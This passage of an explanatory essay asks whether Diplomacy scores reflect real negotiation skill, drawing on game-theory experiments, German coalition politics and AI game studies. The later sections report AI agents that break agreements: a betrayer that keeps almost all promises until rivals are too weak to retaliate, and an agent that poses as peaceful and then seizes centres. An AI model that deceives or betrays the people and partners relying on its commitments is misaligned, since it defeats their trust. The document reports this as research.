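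Dal Bó tested how people respond to a known ending in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005). In the experiment, 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, played a prisoner's dilemma for money through computers. They were anonymous and never had the same partner in more than one game. In half of the sessions, a student rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game would continue. In the other half, everyone knew the number of rounds. A game with a three-quarters chance of another round lasts four rounds on average, so Dal Bó could compare it with games of exactly four rounds.

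After the students had played three games to learn how it worked, 46% of them cooperated in the first round when the ending was random, compared with 35% when they knew there would be four rounds. In the fourth round, 35% cooperated when the ending was random and 11% when they knew it was the last round. That 11% was about as low as the rate in games with only one round.

Dal Bó's experiment also directly tests the condition derived above, using two sets of payoffs. One requires a weight of at least 5/11, as in the lysine example, and the other requires 7/13, or 0.54. When the chance of another round was one half, cooperation could hold under the first set but not under the second. Both partners cooperated in 19% of rounds under the first and 3% under the second. Meeting the condition therefore mattered, but it was far from enough to make most pairs cooperate.

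Cooperation doesn't unravel back to the first round, at least not quickly. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) re-analysed five earlier experiments, including Dal Bó's, in which players knew how many rounds they would play, with 340 participants in all. With practice, people learned to cooperate up to a certain round and then cheat until the end, and they began cheating earlier as they gained more experience. But first-round cooperation rose with experience in games of eight or ten rounds, while it stayed low in games of two or four.

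One explanation for this is that people find it hard to reason backwards through many rounds. Embrey and colleagues prefer the simpler explanation that cooperation is worth more in a longer game. In a new experiment, they varied the number of rounds but kept the value of cooperation the same, and first-round cooperation hardly changed. Their simulations suggest that some cooperation could survive even after a lot of practice.

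People also seem to expect the breakdown. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked participants what they thought their partners would do. The participants' predictions were mostly accurate, and they expected behaviour to develop differently depending on whether the game had a known end.

These experiments involved two people, and in Dal Bó's, cheating a cooperative partner earned less than 20 cents extra in a round. The percentages therefore won't carry over to a cartel or a board game, but the pattern probably will, and it fits the late betrayals in Arnold's class. Cicero's league also had a fixed last year, so regulars there had good reason to plan a betrayal for the final turns.

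### Why Diplomacy is a different kind of game

The same reasoning may not hold alliances together in Diplomacy, even when there is no turn limit and nobody knows when the game will end. Turns in Diplomacy don't all start from the same position, as the rounds of a repeated game do.

Suppose France and Germany have five supply centres each and have left their border undefended. France attacks and takes one German centre. France can now build a sixth unit and Germany has to remove one, so the next year six French units face four German ones. If France then takes two more centres, it will have eight units to Germany's two, and Germany will be able to do little to retaliate, even if it still wants to.

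In the lysine example, this means the cheater's later profits do not fall to 4. If they fall only to 8, the weight on the future must be at least 0.71 to deter cheating (last row of the table). If they stay at 10 or more, cheating pays however patient the player is. A price war is different because it reduces profits but leaves the factories intact. Sewon was financially the weakest of the five firms, but it could defy the other four for months because it could still make lysine and sell it cheaply. Kyowa's idea of buying Sewon out would have removed this threat, roughly as a Diplomacy player removes a neighbour.

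Other Diplomacy players can punish France on Germany's behalf, and they often have reason to, since a France with eight centres threatens them too. But they act in their own interest, so England might instead decide that Germany is finished and take Denmark and Kiel.

Diplomacy therefore rewards people who can tell when a partner is about to become unable to retaliate. That judgement is useful in a conquest or a hostile takeover, but much less so among five companies that will meet again next quarter, where a score built on well-timed betrayals would overstate a player's ability. Scores in the game may also understate the ability of someone with Wilson's talent for designing deals that nobody gains by breaking, because players have no sales figures to report and no money to pay as compensation.

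## Germany's three-party government of 2021 to 2024

Parties that govern together usually publish their agreement, unlike the lysine companies, which hid theirs because it was a crime. In 2021 three German parties signed an agreement to govern for a full four-year term. Their coalition broke up after a little under three years, which led to an early election.

No party came close to a majority in the Bundestag, the German parliament, in the September 2021 election. The seat counts below are from the Federal Returning Officer's *2021 Bundestag Election* (2021).

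| Party | Position | Seats |
|---|---|---|
| SPD | Centre-left | 206 |
| CDU/CSU | Centre-right | 197 |
| Greens | Environmentalist | 118 |
| FDP | Pro-business liberal | 92 |
| AfD | Far right | 83 |
| Left | Socialist | 39 |
| SSW | Danish and Frisian minority | 1 |

The Bundestag itself listed 82 AfD members and one independent, which does not affect what follows. A majority required 369 of the 736 seats.

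### Seven possible majorities

There were seven ways to reach 369 without including a party that the others could do without.

| Parties | Seats |
|---|---|
| CDU/CSU, FDP, AfD | 372 |
| SPD, FDP, AfD | 381 |
| CDU/CSU, Greens, AfD | 398 |
| SPD, CDU/CSU | 403 |
| CDU/CSU, Greens, FDP | 407 |
| SPD, Greens, AfD | 407 |
| SPD, Greens, FDP | 416 |

William Riker's size principle, from *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), is that a coalition should be just big enough to win. If the winners can gain only what the losers lose, each extra partner leaves less for the rest. Diplomacy players act on the same reasoning when three of them eliminate a fourth before agreeing to a draw.

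In 2021 the principle favoured a coalition of the CDU/CSU, FDP and AfD. With government posts divided in proportion to seats, the FDP would have had 25%, compared with 22% in the coalition it joined. The CDU/CSU could have kept the chancellorship instead of going into opposition. But the other parties had ruled out governing with the AfD. The SPD, Greens and FDP instead formed the largest of the seven coalitions, under the SPD's Olaf Scholz.

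A majority of three may be too thin, because members of a party don't always vote together. When the Bundestag elected Scholz chancellor by secret ballot, he got 395 votes, 21 fewer than his coalition's seats, though some members were absent. Riker himself expected larger coalitions when people were unsure what others would do. But the SPD and CDU/CSU together would have had 34 seats more than they needed, so a wish for safety doesn't explain why the parties formed a coalition with 416 seats.

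### Policy, voters and the AfD

Policy doesn't fully explain the choice either. *Modernes Regieren* (2021), a paper from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, compares the parties' answers to 38 policy statements. The SPD and Greens agreed on about two-thirds of them but were 45 seats short of a majority. Of the three possible majorities that did not need the AfD, the SPD and CDU/CSU agreed most often, on just under 40% of the statements. The SPD, Greens and FDP agreed on 24%, and the CDU/CSU, Greens and FDP on 13%. Minor and major questions count equally in these figures, so they are only a rough guide to how easily the parties could have governed together.

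A coalition of the SPD and CDU/CSU would have been smaller than the three-party government and had more in common. But they had governed together for 12 of the previous 16 years. The CDU/CSU had also just had its worst election result ever, and its leaders would probably have struggled to explain to their voters why they should serve under an SPD chancellor.

Diplomacy has no voters, so although a player can refuse on principle to deal with Turkey, nobody outside the game will punish a player who accepts Turkey's help. An alliance with Turkey also requires agreement only on the next few moves. Working out which alliances can win is therefore a larger part of choosing partners in Diplomacy than working out which coalitions have a majority is for a party leader. As a result, a good score in the game overstates how well a player would choose partners in a parliament.

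The refusal to work with the AfD still limits German coalitions. The Lowy Institute describes this "firewall" as above all a statement of political identity for the CDU. It came under strain in Saxony-Anhalt, where the September 2026 state election left the AfD three votes short of a majority in the state parliament (Kissmann 2026, *So läuft die Ministerpräsidentenwahl in Sachsen-Anhalt ab*). When the parliament then elected an AfD politician as its president, Rhein-Zeitung's *Wahl des Ministerpräsidenten in Sachsen-Anhalt ohne CDU* (2026) raised the question of whether some of the votes had come from the CDU.

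Kleinschmidt's *CDU wird bei Siegmund-Wahl in Sachsen-Anhalt den Saal verlassen* (2026) reports that the CDU's members responded by deciding to leave the chamber together during the vote on a state premier, which would prevent any of them from secretly voting for the AfD. The vote was due on 8 December, and Deutschlandfunk's *So läuft die Ministerpräsidentenwahl in Sachsen-Anhalt ab* (2026) doubted that the AfD's candidate would get an absolute majority in the first two rounds. A Diplomacy player never has to take such precautions, because a power's own armies cannot defect.

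### Who got the ministries

The coalition had 17 posts to divide, counting the chancellor and the head of the chancellor's office, who has the rank of a minister. The SPD took eight, the Greens five and the FDP four. Two well-known models of how coalition parties divide posts give quite different results for this government.

The sociologist William Gamson suggested in 1961 that each party in a government gets posts in proportion to the seats it contributes. The SPD contributed 206 of the coalition's 416 seats, so Gamson's law gives it

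17 × 206/416 = 8.4 posts

David Baron and John Ferejohn published a model in 1989 in which the party making the proposal has an advantage. Suppose three equal parties are dividing 100 units and any two of them make a majority. A party chosen at random proposes a division. If a majority rejects it, a proposer is again chosen at random. Each party can expect 33 on average from another round, so it will accept 33 now. The proposer therefore offers 33 to one party and nothing to the other, and keeps 67.

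In this model, seats matter only for the majorities they make possible. Without the AfD, each large party could govern either with the other large party or with both the Greens and the FDP. The Greens and FDP together were therefore worth as much as one large party. We can give each large party a weight of 2 and the Greens and FDP a weight of 1 each, even though the Greens had 26 more seats than the FDP. A majority requires a total weight of 4.

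If each party's chance of proposing matches its weight, the SPD and CDU/CSU each get a third of the posts on average, and the Greens and FDP each get a sixth. When the SPD proposes, it has to give each of its two partners a sixth and can keep two-thirds.

| Party | Gamson's law | Baron and Ferejohn, SPD proposing | Actual posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPD | 8.4 | 11.3 | 8 |
| Greens | 4.8 | 2.8 | 5 |
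| FDP | 3.8 | 2.8 | 4 |

Gamson's law is almost exactly right. Counting all posts equally understates the SPD's share, since the chancellor is more powerful than the minister for building. But for the SPD to have two-thirds of the total value, as Baron and Ferejohn's model predicts, the chancellorship would have to be worth as much as 11 of the other posts.

One government is limited evidence, but research on many governments mostly finds the same pattern. According to Bormann, Golder and Jang (2025), the predicted advantage for the proposer lacks empirical support. Cox (2021) describes the usual pattern as mostly proportional, with a small bias in favour of small parties. The German case fits this description, since the SPD had almost half of the coalition's seats but 40% of the ministries, excluding the chancellor and the head of the chancellor's office. Gamson's law works less well outside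 parliamentary systems, especially where a president forms the government.

A laboratory experiment reported in *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol* gives a reason for caution about the field data. People changed their behaviour with the rules in a way that supported Baron and Ferejohn's theory. But when the researchers analysed the results with the kind of regression used on real governments, it supported Gamson's. This is partly because the largest party usually gets to propose, so a bonus for proposing looks like a reward for having many seats.

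Parties can also weaken the proposer's advantage by changing the order of the talks. After the 2021 election, the Greens and FDP discussed what they could agree on before formally negotiating with the SPD or the CDU, as the Robert Schuman Foundation's analysis of the election also describes. Without them, the SPD and CDU could govern only with each other. By acting together, the Greens and FDP could choose which of the two large parties would lead the government, and the SPD could not easily play them off against each other.

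A Diplomacy player would recognize the position of the Greens and FDP, who could demand a lot in return for their help, much as France did at Vienna once the Four had split. In that respect the game is closer to Baron and Ferejohn's model than to Gamson's. But if parties expect to share posts roughly by size, a skilled bargainer has less to gain. An AI player that had learned to demand as much as possible for its help might gain less in coalition talks than on the board, or offend partners who thought a proportional share was fair.

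### A published agreement without a court

The three parties set out their plans in *Mehr Fortschritt wagen* (roughly, "Daring more progress") in 2021. Its 177 pages cover topics from digital government and child benefits to foreign policy and taxes. The parties promised to raise the minimum wage to €12 an hour and, ideally, to bring the end of coal power forward to 2030. They also promised to pay for more public investment without changing the debt brake, the constitutional limit on borrowing.

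The minimum wage mattered most to the SPD, coal to the Greens and the debt brake to the FDP. Each party could concede an issue it cared less about in return for something it valued more. Diplomacy players also trade favours, but they all want the same 34 supply centres. Cicero, which planned only for the current turn, never had to negotiate a set of promises covering four years.

The last chapter of the agreement deals with how the parties would work together. A coalition committee that included the party leaders, the chancellor and the heads of the parliamentary groups would meet every month, and also whenever one of the parties wanted to discuss something. The cabinet would decide by consensus, so no partner could be outvoted. The Bundestag's *Koalitionsvereinbarungen und Koalitionsausschüsse* (2014) records that earlier coalitions had set up committees for the same purpose.

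In the Bundestag, the three groups promised to vote the same way on everything, including questions the coalition agreement did not cover, so they could not form a different majority for each issue. For example, the SPD and CDU/CSU both favoured higher defence spending and had enough seats to pass it, but the promise let the Greens block it. In Diplomacy, France can work with Italy against Germany and with Germany against England on the same turn. German parties give up that freedom so that they can rely on each other more.

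The Bertelsmann Stiftung thought the governing parties gave up too much by agreeing always to vote together. If parties had been free to vote with whomever they liked, there would have been a Bundestag majority on more than 80% of the 38 statements it examined. The foundation proposed clauses that would let partners disagree openly on a few subjects, such as a motorway speed limit, which the Greens wanted and the FDP opposed. The ÖVP and Greens in Austria had used such a clause for migration policy. The advantage of the German practice is that each party knows its partners will not suddenly vote with the opposition.

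The constitution leaves members of the Bundestag free to follow their conscience, so no court would have made the FDP vote for a coalition bill. The parties accept coalition discipline voluntarily. Breaking it ends the coalition, so a party that does so can lose its ministries and, with them, its influence over the agreement's other promises.

Publishing a coalition agreement also discourages parties from breaking it, because journalists, voters and rivals can check what the government has done. Bertelsmann Stiftung (2021) checked the 294 promises in the agreement of the previous government, formed by CDU/CSU and SPD, and found that it had kept 73% in full and another 5% in part. The government before that had kept 64% in full and 15% in part. These are high rates for promises that no court enforces, though parties choose what to promise and many of the promises were probably easy to keep.

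A Diplomacy player who breaks a promise to an ally loses only that ally's help and perhaps some of the other players' trust. The player's armies stay where they are. A party that leaves a government has to give up its ministries, so someone used to the game might break up a coalition too readily.

### The breakup

In November 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the government could not move €60 billion in unused pandemic credit into its climate fund. The coalition had counted on this money to pay for its plans while keeping the debt brake. Without it, either the FDP had to accept more debt or the SPD and Greens had to accept spending cuts.

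The three parties argued about budgets for another year. On 6 November 2024 Scholz demanded that Christian Lindner, the finance minister and FDP leader, agree to more borrowing, partly to pay for aid to Ukraine. Lindner refused, and Scholz dismissed him. The other FDP ministers resigned, except the transport minister, who left the party instead.

Scholz accused Lindner of betraying his trust, and Lindner accused Scholz of having planned the break. Later that month the FDP published an internal paper showing that its own staff had been planning how the party could leave. Both sides could claim to have honored the coalition agreement, since the SPD wanted to save its spending plans and the FDP its limit on debt. Part of a party leader's skill is ending a partnership so that voters blame the other side.

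### Choosing when to stop

Diplomacy players can end a game early by agreeing to a draw, but no player can do so alone. Scholz could end Germany's coalition by dismissing one minister, but that would not dissolve parliament, and he could not simply call an election.

The constitution provided two ways to end the government early. One was a constructive vote of no confidence, in which the Bundestag removes a chancellor by electing another. The FDP had used it in 1982 to switch from a coalition with the SPD to one with the CDU/CSU. By 2024 the FDP had 91 seats, having lost one when Berlin repeated part of the election (Federal Returning Officer, *Press release no. 10/24 of 1. März 2024*, 2024). It could have formed a majority of 406 seats with the CDU/CSU and Greens, but the CDU/CSU was far ahead in the polls and had more to gain from an election.

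The other way was for Scholz to ask for a vote of confidence and lose it, after which the president could dissolve the Bundestag. Scholz first planned to hold the vote in January 2025 and the election by the end of March. The CDU's leader, Friedrich Merz, wanted both sooner. The two sides negotiated and agreed on an election on 23 February, seven months before the regular date. On 16 December Scholz lost the vote as planned, with 207 votes for him, 394 against and 116 abstentions.

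The parties chose the election date under rules that kept any of them from choosing it alone. Unlike Diplomacy players who face a known last round, they wanted the government to end when voters would treat them well. Diplomacy tests whether a player can prepare for a deadline and, in a limited way, talk others into a draw, but it gives no practice in moving a deadline to a better date.

The old Bundestag could still pass laws after the election, because it stays in office until the new one meets. In March 2025, the CDU/CSU, SPD and Greens used it to loosen the debt brake for defence and create a €500 billion infrastructure fund, although the CDU/CSU had campaigned for keeping the debt brake. The changes needed a two-thirds majority, and the three parties would have been seven votes short in the new Bundestag.

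### Governing with a rival

All three parties of the old government lost votes in the February 2025 election. The SPD fell from 25.7% to 16.4%, the Greens from 14.8% to 11.6%, and the FDP from 11.5% to 4.3%, below the 5% it needed to stay in the Bundestag. The FDP had already been polling around or below 5% before the breakup, so breaking the agreement may not explain its loss. Its leaders may have decided to leave because staying looked just as dangerous.

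The CDU/CSU came first with 208 of the 630 seats, and the AfD second with 152. Merz still refused to govern with the AfD and could not reach a majority with the Greens alone, so he needed the SPD's 120 seats. He had spent the winter attacking the SPD, and in January the CDU/CSU had passed a motion on migration with AfD votes, which the SPD called a breach of the firewall against the AfD. Yet the two parties formed a government in May. Merz failed in the first secret ballot for chancellor, with 310 votes although the coalition held 328 seats, and won in the second.

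German party leaders have to campaign against people they may need a few weeks later. The 2021 coalition agreement even included a promise to compete fairly in state and European elections while the coalition lasted. Diplomacy players may also need a former enemy's help, and good players know not to insult someone they might want as an ally later. But once a power has no units left, nobody needs its player again in that game, whereas the SPD lost more than 80 seats in the 2025 election and was still needed to form a government.

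Their partnership has since come under strain. When the SPD's Bärbel Bas resigned as labour minister in October 2026, she cited a death in her family but also complained of public attacks by members of the coalition partner, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Minister's resignation rocks Germany's coalition*. Blunschi (2026), in *Die Brandmauer hat Risse*, argues that only fear of a new election keeps the two parties together. Their term runs until 2029, but Walker (2026), in *Mehrheit der Deutschen will vorzeitige Neuwahlen*, reports that a majority in a November poll wanted to vote earlier. To replace Merz without an election, the CDU would need a majority for another chancellor. Chatham House's *The AfD's victory in Saxony-Anhalt marks a turning point for Germany* (2026) found no sign in September that the SPD would help.

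## What happens when one rule of the game is changed

The lysine cartel and the German coalition each differed from Diplomacy in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell how much any one difference matters. Experimenters can change one rule and keep the same players. Since 2022, several groups have done this with AI players, in Diplomacy or in simpler games, by making promises enforceable or by letting all the players gain together.

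### Binding contracts in Diplomacy

The closest comparison is a DeepMind study, *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022). The researchers took programs that already played no-press Diplomacy and let them agree on moves for the coming turn. The programs exchanged formal offers, called contracts, rather than sentences.

Some games allowed only a one-turn peace pact. If France and Germany both proposed peace, neither could move into a province the other occupied, enter or hold one of the other's supply centres, or help anyone else do so. In other games, a player could offer each rival a contract that set all the orders for both sides' units. Every player then picked one of the contracts it had offered or received, and a contract took effect only if both sides picked it. France had little reason to offer Germany a one-sided contract, because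 Germany could pick a better one from England.

A program evaluated a contract by simulating the next turn many times and estimating how the deal would change both sides' chances of winning. It used the Nash bargaining solution to favour contracts that gave both sides a good gain over having no deal.

At first the contracts were binding, so a program could choose only orders that its contracts allowed. Programs that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as otherwise identical programs that could not. When they could agree only to peace pacts, they won up to 56% more often. The advantage grew with the number of negotiators in the game, since each had more partners to negotiate with.

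Negotiation doesn't always help this much. Dave de Jonge and colleagues reported on two competitions, in 2017 and 2018, for programs that negotiate in Diplomacy, and none of the entries did significantly better than a program that didn't negotiate. This may be partly because Diplomacy programs were much weaker then, and a program that can't judge positions will also struggle to judge deals. Kramár and colleagues point out that most early programs followed hand-written rules and played far below human level.

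### When programs could break their contracts

The researchers then let some programs break their contracts, as the ordinary rules of Diplomacy allow. The more sophisticated type assumed that its partner would keep the deal and looked for the most profitable reply. For example, if Germany had agreed to move its army out of Munich, France could plan to occupy the city. Against honest negotiators, such programs won two to three times as often.

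The honest negotiators easily beat silent programs when contracts were binding but lost heavily to betrayers once contracts could be broken, even though they were equally skilled at finding good deals in both cases.

Kramár and colleagues tried two defences against betrayal. One kind of program stopped dealing with a betrayer for the rest of the game, which reduced the betrayer's advantage but did not always remove it. The other kind, a sanctioning program, tried to make the betrayer lose. Bachrach and Kramár call it "an opponent with a grudge". Suppose France betrays Germany. If Germany ignores the betrayal, it has a 20% chance of winning and France has a 25% chance. If Germany attacks France, its chance falls to 17% and France's to 15%. An ordinary program would ignore the betrayal, because 20 is more than 17. A sanctioning program subtracts France's chance from its own, gets −5 for ignoring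 the betrayal and 2 for attacking, and attacks.

When most of the players were programs that punished betrayal, betrayers won much less often than those programs did. Such retaliation doesn't require a court or a lasting reputation. It would also work in an anonymous league like Cicero's, because players can tell throughout a game which power betrayed them.

The researchers then tuned a betrayer to do as well as possible against six sanctioning programs. It broke a contract only when it stood to gain a lot immediately and the others had become too weak to hit back, so it kept 99.8% of its peace pacts and 99.7% of its detailed contracts. With peace pacts, it won only 1.7% more often than the sanctioning programs, and with detailed contracts, only 1.0% more often. In the games where it broke a peace pact, which lasted about 101 turns, it waited until turn 82 on average.

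This program kept almost all its promises. In the few games in which it broke a contract, it won about 53% of the time, compared with the 14% expected if all seven players won equally often. It chose to break contracts when it was already strong, so the betrayals don't explain the whole difference. Still, a high rate of kept promises is weak evidence of what a player will do once nobody can punish it.

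Punishing another player also hurts the punisher. In the example, Germany lowers its own chance of winning by three percentage points, while the other five players benefit from a weaker France and give up nothing. Each player would therefore prefer that someone else do the punishing. Kramár and colleagues found that a group of sanctioning programs was nearly stable, but that programs that kept learning might gradually stop punishing or start breaking contracts.

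### Points for disarming

*Welfare Diplomacy* describes a variant of the same name that changes the payoffs. At the end of each year, a power earns points equal to the number of supply centres it controls minus the number of its units. A power with six centres and six units earns nothing that year, but with two units it earns four points. The game lasts a fixed number of years, nobody wins outright, and each player tries to collect as many points as possible.

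The payoffs are no longer constant-sum. Once the powers own all 34 centres, they earn a total of 34 points a year if everyone disarms and none if everyone is fully armed. But a power without units cannot defend its centres, so disarming is safe only if the others have a reason not to attack.

On a simplified board with at least six players, the paper proves that everyone can disarm early without giving anyone a reason to attack, as long as the others would respond by taking the attacker's centres. The timing matters because the game has a fixed end. If everyone disarms only in the last winter, nobody has time to attack, but they collect points just once. If they disarm with two years left, an attacker may profit because the others have too little time to hit back. Disarming even earlier earns everyone more, but it depends on the players being able to organise a joint punishment.

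In 2023 the researchers let copies of one language model play all seven powers for ten game years. GPT-4 scored highest, and Claude 2.0 also scored well, on a measure that rewards an even spread of points among the players. Several other models did no better than a program that chose orders at random. The models took far fewer centres from each other than in standard Diplomacy. Knowing which year is the last should, if anything, make attacks more tempting, so the new payoffs probably made the games calmer.

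However, a single player could easily exploit the peace and profit at the others' expense. The researchers built a player that behaved like the peaceful GPT-4 player until three years had passed or the others had ten or fewer units left between them. It then switched to a program trained on standard no-press Diplomacy and seized centres. Once it had more than ten centres, or only two years remained, it disarmed again and collected points. The peaceful players left their centres undefended, didn't organise a joint response and kept believing in the attacker's good intentions long after the attack began.

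The researchers ran only five games for each condition and a single game for each test of the attacker, and the models are now old. But the attacker's success suggests that skill at standard Diplomacy still matters when everyone can gain from peace. A player needs it to see an attack coming and to make one unprofitable. Standard Diplomacy doesn't measure whether a strong player would notice that disarming was worthwhile, because it never is under the ordinary rules.

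### Trading goods instead of favours

Newer models have played a game in which trade makes everyone richer. *SidConArena* (Feng, Chen and He, 2026) adapts the board game Sidereal Confluence, where each player runs an economy that lacks some of the goods it needs. If one player has spare food and needs industrial goods, and another has the opposite problem, a swap lets both run factories that would otherwise stand idle. Players also bid for colonies and technologies with a currency called ships. All trades are binding, so a player who promises food must deliver it.

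GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash earned the most when one model played every seat. Both were more consistent in their production plans and better at spotting profitable trades. GPT-4o mini did poorly, and so did GLM-4.7, despite being a recent model. General ability therefore wasn't enough to do well. Models also played each other in a tournament, but its 20 games are only weak evidence of how they rank.

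Even without any danger of betrayal, the models bargained badly. One had a scarce good and two potential buyers, but it accepted the first reasonable offer without seeking a better one from the other buyer. Sonnino, by contrast, held out for a better offer when both sides were bidding for Italy in 1915. The models also tended to make sensible choices each turn but failed to invest early in factories that would have benefited them later.

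Feng and colleagues add that the models misjudged what items were worth. GPT-4o mini, for instance, traded industrial goods with a listed value of 3 for one ship with a listed value of 1. This trade may not have been a mistake, because players use ships to buy colonies at auction, and one who badly wants a colony might reasonably give more than the listed value for a ship. The researchers also chose such examples from the game records by hand, so the examples don't show how common such mistakes were.

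Diplomacy players get plenty of practice in comparing offers of help, so the skill behind a good score might carry over to the problem of the two buyers. A good score is weak evidence of skill at pricing or investment, since a supply centre supports one unit whoever owns it and no player can save up for a better unit.

### Four dilemmas and four mechanisms

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much enforcement can help players who otherwise refuse to cooperate. The players were six language models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. The researchers told each model to earn as many points as possible for itself, and tried every combination of models in four simple games.

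| Game | Players | Each gets if all cooperate | Each gets if none do | Most a lone defector can get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 2 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Trust game | 2 | 10 | 4 | 20 |
| Public goods game | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |

In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, but whoever named it gets $2 extra and the other loses $2. Each player wants to name a price just below the other's, and reasoning this way leads both to $2. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. In the public goods game, each player can pay 1 into a pot, which grows by half and is then divided equally.

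When the models played each game once, five of the six defected nearly every time. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated in about half of its games but rarely in the public goods game. Tewolde and colleagues then added one mechanism at a time. In some games, players kept the same partner and had an 80% chance of another round after each one. In others, each player met a new partner every round and could see what that partner had done in the previous three rounds.

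Mediation lets a player hand its decision to a third party, the mediator, whose plan everyone knows. In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator might cooperate for both players if both hand over their decisions, but defect for a player who is the only one to do so. A player who hands over the decision gets 2 if the other does the same. If the other player keeps control and defects, both get 1. Handing over is therefore safe, and a player who refuses gives up the chance of getting 2.

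A contract changes the payoffs. Suppose both players sign one that requires anyone who defects against a cooperating partner to transfer 2 from their payoff to the partner's. A lone defector then ends up with 3 − 2 = 1 and the partner with 0 + 2 = 2, so each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Any transfer greater than 1 would have the same effect. In the experiment, every model proposed a mediator or a contract, and the group voted on which proposal to use.

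The table gives the results averaged over the four games, on a scale where 0 is what the players would earn if everyone defected and 1 is what they would earn if everyone cooperated.

| Mechanism | All six models in equal numbers | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Same partner for many rounds | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partner each round, with that partner's record | 0.32 | not tested |
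| New partner each round, with a fuller record | 0.23 | not tested |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to whichever models earn more. Without a mechanism, cooperative models like GPT-4o lose their users because the other models exploit them. With a contract, a mediator or a lasting partner, models that defect or use the mechanism poorly lose their users instead. GPT-4o, for example, sometimes concluded that it should delegate to the mediator, but then picked an action at random to stay unpredictable.

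The same models, with the same selfish instructions, captured 7% of the possible gain from cooperation under one set of rules and 80% under another. A model that betrays its partners in a game without enforcement may be responding mostly to the rules, and it might be a reliable partner where contracts are enforced.

### Why changing partners makes cooperation so much harder

Such a large gap between repetition with one partner and repetition with many doesn't follow from theory. Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be stable under any of the mechanisms if further rounds are likely enough. Under the condition in the lysine example, cooperation in this prisoner's dilemma needs a weight on the future of at least 0.5, and an 80% chance of another round is well above that.

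When partners stay the same, a player can punish a defection directly. When partners change, the victim has to rely on strangers to punish the defector. Suppose Anna cheats Ben and then meets Carl, who has seen her record and refuses to cooperate with her. Dora, who meets Carl next, may see only that he defected and punish him too. One cheat can thus spoil dealings among people who would otherwise have cooperated.

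The models cooperated slightly less when they had a fuller record, even though it should solve this problem by letting Dora see that Carl had a good reason. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models may handle long histories badly. There is also other evidence that the models didn't use the records as the theory assumes. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner who had defected in the previous round. But they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record, so a good record helped a player very little.

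The models' written reasoning is consistent with this. They sometimes mentioned returning a favour when they had a lasting partner, but never when their partners changed. With changing partners, they mentioned being unsure what the other player intended 58% of the time. People may be better at cooperating with changing partners. In an older experiment that Tewolde and colleagues cite, people tended to give more when help came back indirectly than when it came from the person they had helped, though that experiment used a different game and a different kind of indirect help.

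A single game of Diplomacy is closer to repeated play with the same partners, since the seven players stay together until the game ends or they lose their last unit. A market, or a tournament circuit where players know each other's records, is closer to repeated play with changing partners. An AI player may therefore cooperate less well in a market than it does within one game, even if everyone in the market could look up its past.

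### Contracts that the players write themselves

Somebody has to write a contract before anyone can enforce it. A one-line contract is enough in the prisoner's dilemma, but *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on a harder case. Two players, Red and Blue, cross a small board of red and blue squares, and each move uses up a chip of the same colour as the square. Red starts with red chips and Blue with blue chips. A player who reaches the far corner gets 20 points plus 5 for every chip left over, and a player who doesn't gets nothing. Players can promise to use their own chips for each other's later moves.

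When copies of the same model played each other without contracts, 32% of promised payments failed because the player who had promised either refused or had run out of chips. The failure rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for a small Qwen model.

In the most successful kind of contract, the players agreed on which squares each would pay for, and another model turned their agreement into a list that software carried out automatically. This raised the players' joint score from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

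Contracts in ordinary language did worse. Before each move, a judge model reread the whole negotiation and decided whether the agreement covered that move. On boards where each player needed the other's chips, both reached the goal in 46% of games with these contracts, compared with 61% with no contract and 79% with automatic contracts. The ordinary-language contracts covered about as many squares as the automatic ones. Each player needed two chips from the other, but the contracts provided only about 1.3 on average, so the players still had to make more deals during the game. Models with an ordinary-language contract proposed and agreed on only about half as many of these deals as models with an automatic one. When they declined to trade, they cited their existing contract as a reason 94% of the time, compared with 74% under automatic contracts.

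On half of the boards, Red could reach the goal alone and Blue could not. The automatic contracts raised Blue's average score on these boards by 68% and made no significant difference to Red's, even though Red should have been able to get a better deal because it didn't need Blue.

The scoring helps explain why. Suppose Red can finish alone in six moves with 70 points, but Blue can't finish without one red chip.

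| Deal | Red's score | Blue's score |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 70 | 0 |
| Red pays for one of Blue's moves | 65 | 75 |
| Each pays for one of the other's moves | 70 | 70 |
| Red pays for one move and Blue for two | 75 | 65 |

An equal exchange gives Red only what it could have had alone, even though it looks fair. On these boards, 49% of the contracts gave both players the same number of squares to pay for. Wyse and colleagues suspect that the models missed better terms because finding them required planning a new route while negotiating over it.

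Red bargained harder when the players could promise each other points instead of moves. Under this rule, a take-it-or-leave-it offer brought Red an average of 7.4 points more than Red promised in return. The models could evidently use a strong position when the stakes were stated in points, but they often missed it when they had to work out a deal's value from the board.

### What a score without contracts can miss

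In ordinary Diplomacy, no promise is enforceable, so a player's score depends partly on judging when others will break their word and when it is safe to break one's own. When courts or software enforce agreements, that judgement matters less, and the ability to find a good deal and write terms that cover one's needs matters more. Scores in ordinary Diplomacy therefore understate the ability of players like DeepMind's honest negotiators, which lost to betrayers, and overstate how well a skilled betrayer would do under enforceable contracts.

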